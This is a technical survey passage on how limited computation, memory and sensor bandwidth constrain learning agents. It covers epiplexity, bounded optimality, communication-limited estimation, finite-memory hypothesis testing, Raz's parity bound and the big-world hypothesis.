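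The formal definition of epiplexity doesn't fully solve the problem of the hidden key. The best program may still contain the key, which adds only the key's length to |P|, however long the key would take to find. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) accordingly describes epiplexity as a static quantity that measures the structure available in principle, not the resources needed to learn it. The problem is smaller in practice because Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks they have trained, and count the training time towards T.

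### Estimating epiplexity

Prequential coding gives a simple estimate of how long a description of a trained network would be. It measures the network's loss on each piece of data before the network learns from it, then adds up how far each loss lies above the final loss. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 8 to 3 bits per token over the first million tokens and then stays at 3. The area above the final loss is a triangle of ½ × 5 × 1,000,000, so the estimate is 2.5 million bits. The estimate is low for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once. The method is only a heuristic, because it doesn't produce a description of that length.

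*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for encoding a trained network. A teacher network learns from real data. A student network proposes training examples, and the teacher selects among them so that the student in effect learns from the teacher's predictions. The code records only which proposals the teacher accepted. Each selection takes about as many bits as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's, so it takes few bits when they already agree. Anyone with the list of selections can rebuild the student exactly, without the teacher or the real data.

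If the two networks have the same design, this estimate takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The simple estimate is typically several times larger, but Finzi and colleagues found that the two estimates usually rank datasets similarly. Both depend on the type of network and the training method, so the objection about the choice of V partly applies here too. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that both take too much computation for a network to use directly as a training goal.

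### What the experiments found

Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict it 48 steps later. Three rules of equal length gave very different results:

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
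|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Fell quickly, then levelled off |
| 30 | Maximal | Almost none | Did not fall |
| 54 | Medium | High | Kept falling slowly |

Rule 54 produces patterns that move along the row and collide, and a network can learn to recognise them. Rule 30 is also deterministic, but no network in the test learned to recognise any pattern in its output.

More computing power can reduce the amount there is to learn, so an agent too slow to simulate its world may need to know more about it than a fast one. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity at first rose with computing power, probably because the networks learned more of the moving patterns and their collisions. Above a certain level of computing power, the best method was to work through intermediate states, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. These networks had probably learned the short rule itself and had enough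 computing power to apply it repeatedly.

The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but inferring the moves from the position is much harder. The harder order gave higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. After further training, networks that had learned from it were about as good at chess puzzles as the others, and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

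Text contained more structure than images, although the images contained more information in total. More than 99% of the information in one set of small images was random detail. For very large datasets, Finzi and colleagues give a formula based on how loss falls with more training data. With unlimited computation, it gives about 90 billion bits of structure in a trillion tokens of text, or roughly 3% of the total information, and about 5 billion bits in a trillion tokens of small images, or less than 0.2%. The greater structure in text may help explain why training on it improves performance on so many other tasks, though text and images differ in many other ways.

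Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, and Takahashi and Hayashi say that it doesn't guarantee success in reaching goals.

### The best program for a given machine

A theory of what a limited agent should do also has to take its computing power into account. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward given what it has observed, but often no program can compute that action before the next observation arrives. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore propose choosing the best program instead of the best action. For a machine M and a set of environments E, a bounded-optimal agent runs the program

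l* = argmax over programs l that M can run of V(l, M, E),

where V is the expected value of running l on M in E. The effects of slow computation are already part of V.

One of their examples is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays chess under tournament rules. A program that searches every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it would lose on time. The memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, and at least one of these has the highest expected score against a given group of opponents. Any such program is bounded-optimal, even if it often plays moves that are not the best.

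An agent could instead choose the best amount of thinking for each decision, but *Computational Limits*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, points out that thinking about whether to keep thinking may take time away from the problem itself. Bounded optimality avoids an endless series of such decisions because the whole program is judged by its results. The best controller with B bits of memory is a similar idea, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

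### When a crude program wins

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with three decision rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. Acting on their answers earns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. A deadline arrives at a random moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and an agent that has no answer by then earns nothing. Suppose there is also an exact rule that earns 1 but takes 9 seconds. A rule's expected reward is the reward for its answer multiplied by the probability that it finishes in time:

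| Running time | Reward if finished | Expected reward | On a machine four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | **0.25** | 0.44 |
| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 9 seconds | 1.0 | 0.10 | **0.78** |

The best program depends on the machine as well as the task. The 5-second rule earns two and a half times as much as the exact rule on the slow machine, but the exact rule is the best of the four on the fast machine.

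A program can also run several rules in turn and, when the deadline arrives, act on the best answer it has so far. This doesn't help on the slow machine, where no sequence earns more than 0.25. It did help in a simulation of a letter-sorting machine that could read postcodes with any of 40 neural networks of different speeds. When about six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when the arrival times varied more.

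### Finding the best program

The main objection to bounded optimality is that finding the best program may be intractable. Nobody can test 2^(2²⁶) chess programs. Even choosing the best sequence of known rules can be hard. Russell and Subramanian cite John Binder's result that, for arbitrary deadline distributions, an algorithm that can only look up the distribution's values needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case. They accept that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for larger classes of programs.

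The best sequence can always run its rules in order of increasing quality, but that still leaves about a trillion possible sequences for 40 rules. If the deadline has a uniform or exponential distribution, the paper's algorithms find the best sequence in a number of steps that grows only with the square or cube of the number of rules. For other distributions, they can find a sequence close to the best in polynomial time.

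The rules and their quality don't have to be known in advance either. If a learning method finds rules within 0.02 of the best ones and estimates their quality to within 0.01, the resulting program is at most 0.04 worse than the best. This result covers only programs built from the kind of rules the method can learn, not every program the machine could run.

Another response is to relax the goal. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a constant k such that, in every sufficiently complex environment, the program on a machine k times as fast does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and Russell and Subramanian show that an asymptotically optimal algorithm is a special case of their definition.

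This version allows us to build one program for many kinds of deadline. The program runs the best available method for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. If the real deadline is t seconds, the first method designed for at least t seconds has a limit below 2t, and all the methods up to and including it take less than 4t in total. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes that method before the deadline.

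The relaxed definition can be too lenient for an agent whose hardware is fixed. In a version that uses average performance, the exact rule in the table qualifies with k = 1.2 because it would also earn 0.25 on a machine 1.2 times as fast, even though it earns 0.10 on the agent's actual machine. The definition excludes more programs when environments can become arbitrarily complex, because no fixed k lets a program whose running time grows with the square of the problem's size keep up with one whose running time grows in proportion to the size.

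These replies work best when a designer searches for the program beforehand, perhaps on a much larger computer. An agent that improves its own program must search with the same limited machine it uses to act. Russell and Subramanian note that if such an agent's program is too small, the program may never settle into one best form, and the agent would have to keep rewriting it as it becomes obsolete.

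## How narrow sensors and small memories slow learning

A narrow sensor or a small memory reduces the reward an agent can get even when it knows the rules of its world. If the agent has to learn those rules from what it observes, these limits also increase the number of observations it needs, and in some cases no number is enough.

### Learning frequencies one bit at a time

Suppose a machine shows one of k symbols at each step, independently and with fixed probabilities, and an agent wants to learn those probabilities. Let ε be the largest error the agent accepts in its estimate for any set of symbols. An agent that sees every symbol needs about k/ε² observations, ignoring constant factors. Acharya, Canonne and Tyagi (2018), in *Distributed Simulation and Distributed Inference*, proved that if only l bits about each observation get through, and l is less than log₂ k, the agent needs about

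k² / (2^l ε²)

observations, which is k/2^l times as many.

Reporting one of 1,024 symbols in full takes 10 bits. A sensor that passes only 1 bit per observation multiplies the number of observations needed by about 512, up to a constant factor. For an error of 0.1, this means roughly 50 million observations instead of 100,000. Each further bit halves the number. In the original setting, many separate observers each see one symbol and send a short message to a referee, who has unlimited memory and keeps every message. The extra observations are therefore due entirely to the narrow channel.

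A one-bit message can answer a question such as whether the symbol was number 17, and the answer will usually be no. Acharya and colleagues showed how to recover complete observations from such answers. The agent asks about each symbol twice, using a new observation each time, which takes 2,048 observations for 1,024 symbols. If exactly one symbol gets a yes the first time, and that symbol gets a no the second time, the agent records it. Otherwise it discards the batch. The probability of recording symbol i is then

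pᵢ × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k).

Everything after pᵢ is the same for all symbols, so the recorded symbols have the right frequencies. With a refinement for very common symbols, each recorded symbol takes at most 20k messages on average. The agent can then apply any ordinary learning method to the recorded symbols.

For learning all k probabilities, no method beats this by more than a constant factor, even if the agent chooses each question based on earlier answers. A narrower goal can take far fewer observations. To test only whether all symbols are equally likely, the agent can split them at random into two equal groups and record which group each observation belongs to. For 1,024 symbols, this takes about 23 times as many observations as a full view would, rather than 512 times. If the agent also knows that the symbols are listed from most to least likely, 1 bit is as good as 10. It can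 just record whether each symbol falls in the first half of the list, because unequal probabilities would make the first half more common.

Barnes, Han and Özgür (2019) found in *Lower Bounds for Learning Distributions under Communication Constraints via Fisher Information* that the effect of a narrow channel can even differ in kind between families of distributions. The effect also depends on where the learning happens. In *Achievability results for statistical learning under communication constraints* (2009), the sending device has all the training data before it sends any bits. It can estimate the distribution itself and send only a short description, so the learner doesn't have to infer the distribution from fragments of the data.

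### One framework for sensors and memories

Shamir (2014), in *Fundamental Limits of Online and Distributed Algorithms for Statistical Learning and Estimation*, used one model to describe both narrow sensors and small memories. A learner receives m batches of n examples each. After each batch it writes a message of at most b bits, which may depend on that batch and all earlier messages, and at the end it answers from the messages alone. Here b is the learner's memory size if it keeps only its latest message, or the number of bits its sensor passes per batch if it keeps them all. A lower bound on the number of examples needed in this model therefore applies to both limits.

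In Shamir's main example, hide-and-seek, a learner has to find the one lamp in a panel of d lamps that lights up with probability ½ + ρ. The others each light up half the time. If the learner gets full views of the panel, it needs about log(d)/ρ² views. If it sees one view at a time and can record only b bits about each, it needs at least about (d/b)/ρ².

Suppose one of a million lamps is biased and is on 60% of the time. About 3,800 full views are enough to find it with 99% probability. If the learner receives only 1 bit per view, Shamir's theorem implies that, for some positions of the lamp, it needs at least 57,000 views for a 50% chance of finding it. The real number is probably far higher. The obvious method, checking small groups of lamps one after another, takes about 100 million views at 1 bit per view, times a logarithmic factor.

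The proof limits how much each message can reveal about which lamp is biased. A b-bit message about d lamps contains on average only b/d bits about any one of them, unless the learner already knows which lamp to look at. The biased lamp's behaviour provides only about ρ² bits about which lamp is biased. By the data processing inequality, a message reveals at most the smaller of these two amounts about the lamp's identity. Shamir proved a tighter limit of about their product, ρ²b/d, so the learner needs many messages to collect the log₂ d bits that identify the lamp.

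The same reasoning applies to an agent that repeatedly chooses among d options and can extract b bits per round about how all of them performed. After T rounds, its total shortfall against the best single option is at least on the order of √((d/b)T) in the worst case. Going from 1 bit to 4 bits per round halves this bound. The bound holds even if the agent chooses which bits to keep as it learns.

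Some problems require much more memory than it takes to store one example. One is sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a few related features out of d. Shamir proved that a learner processing the data one example at a time needs about d² bits of memory to learn from as few examples as an unrestricted learner. With 1,000 features there are about 500,000 pairs, any of which could be the related pair.

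### Endless data and a finite memory

A small enough memory can keep an agent from ever becoming certain. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the agent has to say which. With unlimited memory it can count heads, and its probability of error falls towards zero. In 1970 Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover found the lowest error that an agent with m memory states can approach after endless flips. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, give it as

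1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2)).

Each possible observation has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. γ is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. Heads is 1.5 times as likely with the first coin as with the second, and tails is two thirds as likely, so γ = 1.5 / (2/3) = 2.25. The lowest limiting error is therefore 1/(1 + 1.5^(m−1)), or about 2.5% for ten states.

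| Memory states | Bits | Lowest limiting error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 23% |
| 8 | 3 | 5.5% |
| 16 | 4 | 0.23% |
| 32 | 5 | 0.00035% |

The proof compares how often the agent is in each memory state, in the long run, with each coin. The ratio of these two frequencies shows how strongly a state favours one coin. If we put the states in order of this ratio, it can grow by at most a factor of γ from one state to the next, because no single flip separates the coins by more than that. The ratios at the two ends of the list therefore differ by at most γ^(m−1). If the agent errs with probability e for either coin, it follows that

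(e / (1 − e))² ≥ 1 / γ^(m−1),

which gives the formula.

To approach this limit, the agent arranges its states in a row and moves up after heads and down after tails. A plain ten-state counter is wrong 11.6% of the time. Hellman and Cover made the two end states hard to leave. The agent leaves the top state only after tails, and the bottom state only after heads, and in both cases only if a separate, unlikely random event also occurs. It then spends nearly all its time at the ends, where errors are rarest, and its error rate approaches 2.5%. Making the random event rarer brings the error rate closer to the limit but makes the agent slower to settle.

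The theorem assumes that the agent's rules don't change with time. If the agent has a clock that doesn't count toward its memory, three memory states are enough to bring the error as close to zero as desired, for example by testing for longer and longer runs of heads or tails. Kutay and colleagues allowed their controllers this kind of clock, but a real clock needs more and more memory as time passes. The theorem also assumes that no single observation is nearly conclusive. If readings have normally distributed noise, an occasional extreme reading is nearly conclusive, and an agent that waits for such readings needs only two states. An agent without a source of randomness can wait for long runs in place of the random event, but for these two coins it then needs about twice as many states, or one more bit of memory, to reach the same error.

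Estimating a coin's bias takes more memory than choosing between two known values. Berg and colleagues note that with m states, the lowest achievable mean squared error is on the order of 1/m, however long the agent observes. One method approximates a window of the last m − 1 flips by storing only a count of heads. It raises the count by one after heads with probability equal to the share of tails in the imagined window, and lowers it by one after tails with probability equal to the share of heads. With 101 states and a fair coin, the typical error stays at 5 percentage points however many flips follow. Since 101 states can store any bias to the nearest percentage point, most of this error comes from updating the estimate rather than storing it, as with the robot on the ring.

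Shamir points out that limits of this type usually matter only when the number of observations is exponential in the memory size. They are relevant to a simple organism or a tiny circuit, but not to an ordinary computer used to tell two coins apart.

### Hidden parities

A computer may have plenty of memory to store an answer but too little to find it. In parity learning, an agent has to find a hidden string x of n bits. At each step it sees a random string a of n bits and one further bit b, which is 1 if the number of places where a and x both have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. If x is 101 and a is 110, there is one such place, so b is 1.

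Each observation is a linear equation about x. An agent can store about n observations and solve for x by Gaussian elimination, which takes on the order of n² bits of memory. It can instead test every candidate string in turn, which takes little more than n bits but exponentially many observations. Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that any agent with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many observations.

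With n = 1,000, storing the equations takes about a million bits, or about 250,000 with a more economical version of the method. By the constants Berg and colleagues give, an agent with fewer than 40,000 bits of memory needs at least 2⁴⁰ observations, or about a trillion, even though the answer takes only 1,000 bits to store. This is partly because any wrong guess for x, even one with a single wrong bit, predicts b correctly exactly half the time. The agent therefore can't tell when a guess is close, so it can't start from a rough guess and improve it.

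Raz's proof represents the agent as a branching program, a diagram with one layer for each time step and one point in each layer for each memory state. Suppose first that every memory state stands for a set of equations that the agent knows to be true. The argument then has four steps:

1. To find x, the agent must at some point reach a state with n/5 independent equations. Pick one such state as the target.
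2. Count the independent equations that follow both from what the agent knows now and from the target's equations. This overlap has to grow from 0 to n/5.
3. A new observation can increase the overlap only if its string a is a combination of strings from the agent's present equations and the target's. The probability of this is at most 2^(−3n/5).
4. This unlikely event has to happen n/5 times, so the probability of reaching the target is of the order 2^(−cn²) for some constant c. An agent with too few bits has too few memory states for all these probabilities to add up to anything noticeable.

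The harder part is showing that an agent of this special kind can imitate any other. The imitation increases the number of memory states needed by a factor exponential in n², but the argument allows for that many.

The theorem depends on the agent being unable to return to an observation it didn't store, though it can always get a new one that is just as informative. Theories of ordinary computation assume that the input stays available, and Raz notes that their bounds on time and memory are much weaker. Letting the agent go through the same data twice doesn't remove the difficulty. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) recounts that an agent with two passes and much less than n^1.5 bits of memory still needs at least about 2^√n observations, and tightens such bounds for any constant number of passes.

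Later work extended the result to hidden strings with few 1s, to noisy answers, which raise the memory requirement, and to a large class of problems in which the possible rules give nearly unrelated answers. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) covers rules that are low-degree polynomials. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) proves exponential trade-offs for finding a point that satisfies a set of constraints very precisely. Raz also describes an encryption scheme based on the same difficulty, in which two people share a key x and use each b to hide one bit of a message. An eavesdropper with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory can't learn the key unless the two people use it exponentially many times.

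### Worlds with more structure

These theorems differ in which cases they cover. The lower bounds on learning frequencies and on hide-and-seek are worst-case results, so they guarantee only that some set of probabilities or some position of the lamp is hard. Hellman and Cover's formula is exact for any given pair of coins. Raz's theorem holds for a string chosen at random, so the difficulty extends beyond a few unlucky strings. But the kind of rule it concerns is unusual, because partial knowledge of the rule is worthless.

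The same setting becomes easy if the agent knows that x contains a single 1, so that b copies one bit of a. With n = 1,000, the agent can use 1,000 bits of memory, instead of hundreds of thousands, to record which of the 1,000 candidates still fit the data. Each observation rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, and after 20 observations the right one is almost certainly the only one left.

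Rules that add up many small effects also seem easier to learn with limited memory. In linear regression, the agent predicts a number from a weighted sum of d measurements and has to learn the weights. Berg and colleagues describe a proof that an agent with at most d²/4 bits of memory needs on the order of d × log log(1/ε) observations to reach a very small error ε, while an agent with enough memory needs d. Even for an error of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the extra factor is only about 5. This is a lower bound, so the agent may need more observations, but nobody has shown that it needs exponentially many, as it does for parities. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* notes that the memory needed for efficient learning is still not known to within a polynomial factor for several familiar kinds of rule between these extremes, such as decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs.

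An agent may have to find structure before it can benefit from it. *Information-constrained optimization*, by Acharya, Canonne and colleagues, studies algorithms that look for the minimum of a function but receive only limited information about its slope at each step. For the standard classes of functions, adapting what an algorithm measures to earlier results gives almost no advantage in the worst case. The paper also constructs a problem in which only some coordinates of the slope matter, and these follow a pattern. On this problem, an algorithm that first finds the pattern and then measures only the coordinates that matter learns faster, by a polynomial factor, than one that fixes its measurements in advance.

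### Choosing something cheaper to learn

An agent with too little time to learn the best action can aim for a good one instead. In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) used rate-distortion theory to choose this target action for an agent that repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown average rewards. The target may fall somewhat short of the best action, but identifying it takes fewer bits of information about the world.

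Suppose there are 1,024 actions whose average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in an unknown order. Identifying the best one takes 10 bits. Identifying a target chosen at random from the best 64 takes only 4 bits, and the average reward falls by about 0.03.

The agent looks for the target that minimises

I(world; target) + β × E[(shortfall in reward)²].

The designer sets β, and a larger β makes the agent more demanding. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

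1. It draws a set of possible worlds from its current beliefs.
2. It uses the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to work out how likely each action is to be the target in each of these worlds.
3. It picks one of the worlds at random and takes an action with the target probabilities for that world.
4. It updates its beliefs with the reward it receives.

When β is very large, this becomes Thompson sampling, a widely used method in which the agent picks a plausible world and takes the action that would be best in that world.

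With a suitable β, the agent's expected regret over T steps, measured against always taking the best action, is at most

2√(Γ × T × I) + 2Tε,

where I is the information needed to identify a target, ε is the target's typical shortfall (the root of its mean square), and Γ limits how much squared regret the agent incurs for each unit of information it gains. The first term is the cost of learning the target, and the second is the cost of settling for it. In the example, aiming for the best 64 actions cuts the first term by 37% but adds about 0.07 per step, so the lower target gives the better bound only if the agent has few steps. The bound holds for every possible target at once, so the one with the best balance determines the guarantee. At one extreme, as *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, an agent that accepts any action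 needs 0 bits, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

In simulations with up to 250 actions, the agent found a satisfactory action sooner than it could have found the best one for many values of β. For some values, it even found the best action faster than Thompson sampling did. Saving these observations takes extra computation, because the agent solves a new rate-distortion problem at every step, with up to 100 iterations in the experiments. The theory also assumes that each action affects only the reward that follows it, so it doesn't cover delayed consequences.

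### Learning time and the agent's own states

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) allows for delayed consequences. Earlier guarantees for such problems typically depended on the number of states in the world, so they are of little use to an agent whose world is far bigger than its memory. Dong and colleagues replaced that number with S, the number of situations the agent distinguishes. After each observation, the agent uses a fixed rule to update which of these situations it takes itself to be in. It keeps a table with an estimated value for each of its A actions in each situation. It starts with optimistic estimates, always takes the action that looks best, and corrects the estimates as rewards arrive. The agent also needs memory for the table and its counts of past visits, so S describes only part of its memory state.

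One example is a service station that holds at most one customer. Each customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always finishes in one step, while slow service is free and finishes at each step with probability ½. New customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen had a long wait, but the agent can tell only whether a customer is present.

Always serving fast is the best policy and earns $0.50 per step. An agent that tries fast service only occasionally sees almost no benefit. If it serves fast 10% of the time, the probability that all of the last twelve customers were served in one step is still less than 1 in 1,000. In simulations, the agent with the optimistic table eventually learned that its choices affected later arrivals, and its earnings rose. Two simpler agents stayed with slow service.

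The guarantee depends on the distortion Δ. This is the largest difference in the best achievable future reward, for any action, between two histories that the agent treats as the same situation. In the long run, the agent's average reward per step is at most 4Δ below that of the best policy in the world, however many states the world has. In some worlds, no policy based on the agent's situations can get closer than Δ. If Δ is zero, the total regret after T steps is at most about

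(√(S × A) + τ) × T^(4/5),

plus terms that matter less as T grows. Here τ measures how long it takes to judge a policy by its average reward.

The bound on average regret per step then falls in proportion to T^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many steps. Adding one bit of memory doubles the number of situations. When √(S × A) is much larger than τ, this doubling means the bound takes about 5.7 times as many steps to reach a given level. An agent with a short life may therefore do better with a cruder description of its situation. Because these figures come from an upper bound, a particular agent may learn much faster.

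The limit of 4Δ can also be too loose to be useful. Rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, but Δ compares totals of future reward, so the limit guarantees nothing once confusing two histories can lose the agent a quarter of one step's maximum reward. At the service station, a bad reputation can drive away several customers before it recovers, so the theorem probably guarantees nothing there, although the agent did well in simulation. The rule that assigns histories to situations is also fixed, so if it merges histories that call for different actions, further experience can't separate them. Dong and colleagues mention MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own update rule, but their theorem doesn't cover such agents.

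## Agents smaller than their world

If an agent's memory doesn't distinguish between histories that require different actions, the agent may never earn the best possible reward, however long it learns. Javed and Sutton (2024) treat this as the normal situation for a learning agent. Under their big world hypothesis, the world is so much bigger than the agent that the agent may not be able to store the best fixed policy. Such an agent does better if it keeps adapting an approximate policy to its recent experience.

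### Regret that never vanishes

Kumar and colleagues formalize this idea as the problem of finding the agent with the highest long-run average reward among those that stay within a fixed amount of computation per step. In the more usual picture, an agent learns about something fixed and eventually finishes learning. Suppose the unknown thing has an entropy of H bits, and the agent's loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what then happened. Over T predictions, the best agent without limits has an average regret of at most H/T bits relative to an agent that knew the unknown thing from the start. If H is 10, the average regret over a thousand predictions is at most 0.01 bits.

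A memory limit can keep regret from vanishing even in a very simple world. In one of their examples, an agent predicts a sequence of bits in which each bit differs from the previous one with a fixed, unknown probability p, which is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4. An agent with enough memory learns which value p has, then predicts a change if p is 0.8 and no change if p is 0.4. It is right 70% of the time on average. An agent with 1 bit of memory has to fit everything it uses for its prediction into that bit. If it stores the latest bit of the sequence, it has no room for evidence about p. It can then be right 60% of the time on average by always predicting a change, but it stays 10 percentage points behind however long the sequence runs.

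Whether storing the latest bit is the best use of this memory, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, depends on the possible values of p. If p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, an agent that stores the latest bit does no better than chance. If it instead stores its own prediction, it can predict 1 after a 0 and the opposite of its previous prediction after a 1. This rule is right about 58% of the time. No rule with two memory states reaches the 90% that an agent with enough memory achieves, so the regret persists.

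### A fixed world that looks changing

Kumar and colleagues also describe an agent that predicts electricity prices in a market with two seasons, each with its own fixed pattern. Suppose each season lasts 90 days and the agent only has to predict whether the price will rise or fall. It is always right once it knows the season's pattern and right half the time before that. An agent that can store both patterns only has to learn each one once.

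A smaller agent has room for only one pattern. If it keeps the first one for good, it is right 75% of the time over the year. If it overwrites its memory each season and takes 10 days to learn the new pattern, it is right 94% of the time. Forgetting is therefore better unless relearning takes more than 45 days. Although the market repeats itself exactly, the small agent has to relearn its pattern every season, as it would in a market that really changed.

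Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, define a changing world relative to the agent in this way. A world is non-stationary for an agent if

I(next observation; later observations | memory state)

does not fade to zero. The first days of each season tell the small agent something about the remaining days that its memory lacks. They tell the larger agent nothing it doesn't already know.

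Tests of continual learning often measure how well an agent still performs old tasks. Under the average-reward objective, performance on old tasks matters only if they come back, and even then an agent may do well by relearning them quickly. Kumar and colleagues compare this with a person who relearns how to fill in the same tax form every year. One weakness of the objective is that it averages over endless time, so wasting the first 10,000 steps, or any finite number, doesn't lower an agent's score.

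For an agent that makes the best predictions its memory allows, the loss from limited memory has two parts, forgetting and implasticity. Forgetting is information about the future that the old memory contained but neither the new memory nor the latest observation contains. Implasticity is information about the future that the latest observation contained but the agent failed to store. Kumar and colleagues calculated both for an agent that tracks a drifting quantity by moving its stored estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new reading. Over most of α's range, raising α increases forgetting and reduces implasticity. The best α is smaller when the quantity drifts more slowly, but it doesn't depend on how much memory the agent has. An agent with more memory should therefore use it to store the same weighted average of past readings more precisely. The calculation treats rounding errors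 as random noise and leaves out the memory the agent would need to find the best α itself.

### Criteria for a big-world simulator

Many existing tests create change artificially. In Permuted MNIST, for example, an agent learns to recognise handwritten digits, and at intervals the test shuffles the pixels of every image in a new way. These changes are abrupt and unlike most changes outside a laboratory. Even an agent with unlimited memory would have something new to learn after each one. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues propose two criteria for a better test world.

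The first criterion is that extra capacity should keep reducing error. Let L(c) be the lowest prediction error an agent with capacity c can achieve, minus the error of an agent that remembers everything. L(c) must fall roughly in proportion to 1/c^k for some positive k. If k = 1, cutting L(c) to a tenth takes ten times as much capacity. The drifting room temperature, for which Wen and colleagues solved the memory-limited prediction problem, fails this test. Each extra bit divides L(c) by four, so going from 5 bits to 10 divides it by about a thousand, and adding more bits soon reduces the error by almost nothing.

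The second criterion is that the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning. A world can fail this criterion even if it keeps showing the agent new things. Suppose a world contains a million unrelated facts and tests the agent on one of them, chosen at random, at each step. An agent with room for a thousand facts constantly meets facts it doesn't know. But any thousand facts are as useful as any other thousand, so it can fill its memory once and then stop learning.

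Their example of a suitable world is Rule 110, a cellular automaton like those Finzi and colleagues used, but able to run any computer program. The agent sees part of the row and predicts it several steps ahead, while the cells it can't see gradually influence those it can. In tests with neural networks, doubling the networks' capacity roughly halved the error on longer-range predictions. Some networks stopped learning after a while, although continuing to learn would have helped.

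These tests support the first criterion only over a limited range. The agent saw 16 of the simulated row's 32 cells, and the row restarted every 100 steps, so a large enough agent could learn everything about it. The errors also come from particular networks trained in a particular way, while L(c) refers to the best possible agent of each size.

### An agent made of its world's cells

In the work described so far, the researcher sets a limit on the agent's capacity. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives a limit from the fact that the agent is part of its world.

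Their world is an endless collection of cells, each containing one of a fixed set of symbols, with only finitely many cells non-blank at any time. It is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation, and local, meaning every cell follows the same rule, which depends on a finite number of nearby cells. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell is black or white and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell one step ahead requires knowing 9 cells, two steps ahead requires 25, and ten steps ahead requires 441.

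The agent is an automaton that occupies some of these cells. One finite set of cells holds its internal state, and others serve as its input and output. The world's rule updates the agent, possibly taking several steps for each step of the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells contain everything outside that can affect the internal cells during one update, the agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many world states and acts as a policy with memory. The loop of observation, memory update and action can therefore arise inside a single system with no built-in division between agent and world.

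If an agent's internal state occupies n black-or-white cells, its memory size B is at most n bits. With a constant input, an agent with ten such cells must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. Growing doesn't remove the limit, because a bigger agent is still finite in an unlimited world.

Lewandowski and colleagues mention two further limits, which correspond to limits on sensor bandwidth and processing rate, but they don't calculate how large these are. An automaton can't be arbitrarily small, so it can't observe or change its world in arbitrarily fine detail. It may also run more slowly than its world, with each of its steps taking several steps of the world.

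### Interactivity

A limit on capacity doesn't by itself imply that an agent should keep learning. For that, Lewandowski and colleagues give the agent a goal called interactivity. They define it using algorithmic complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces a string x. A million zeros have a very low complexity, while a million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits. The agent's behaviour is the sequence of its inputs and outputs, and its interactivity is

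K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where the future extends a fixed number of steps. An agent that repeats one action has almost no interactivity, because its future is simple. An agent that acts on coin flips has almost none either, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. High interactivity requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past.

Their main theorem states that the highest interactivity an agent of capacity C can reach lies between αC and C, up to constants, for some fraction α below 1. To prove the lower bound, they describe an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to simulate a smaller automaton and search through its possible futures.

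The upper bound assumes that the agent generates its entire behaviour, including its inputs. This holds for an agent that observes only its own actions, but not for agents in general. Suppose a device with 1 bit of memory sits next to a loudspeaker that keeps repeating the same random million-bit signal. The device's future inputs are complex but predictable from its past inputs. By the definition, its interactivity over a long enough future is therefore about a million bits, far above its capacity.

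The link between interactivity and learning rests on what Lewandowski and colleagues call the interactivity thesis: "Interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour." They describe the thesis as speculative and philosophical, and some cases count against it. A device that endlessly plays a random thousand-bit recording from its own memory never adapts to anything, yet it has an interactivity of nearly a thousand bits, close to the most its memory allows.

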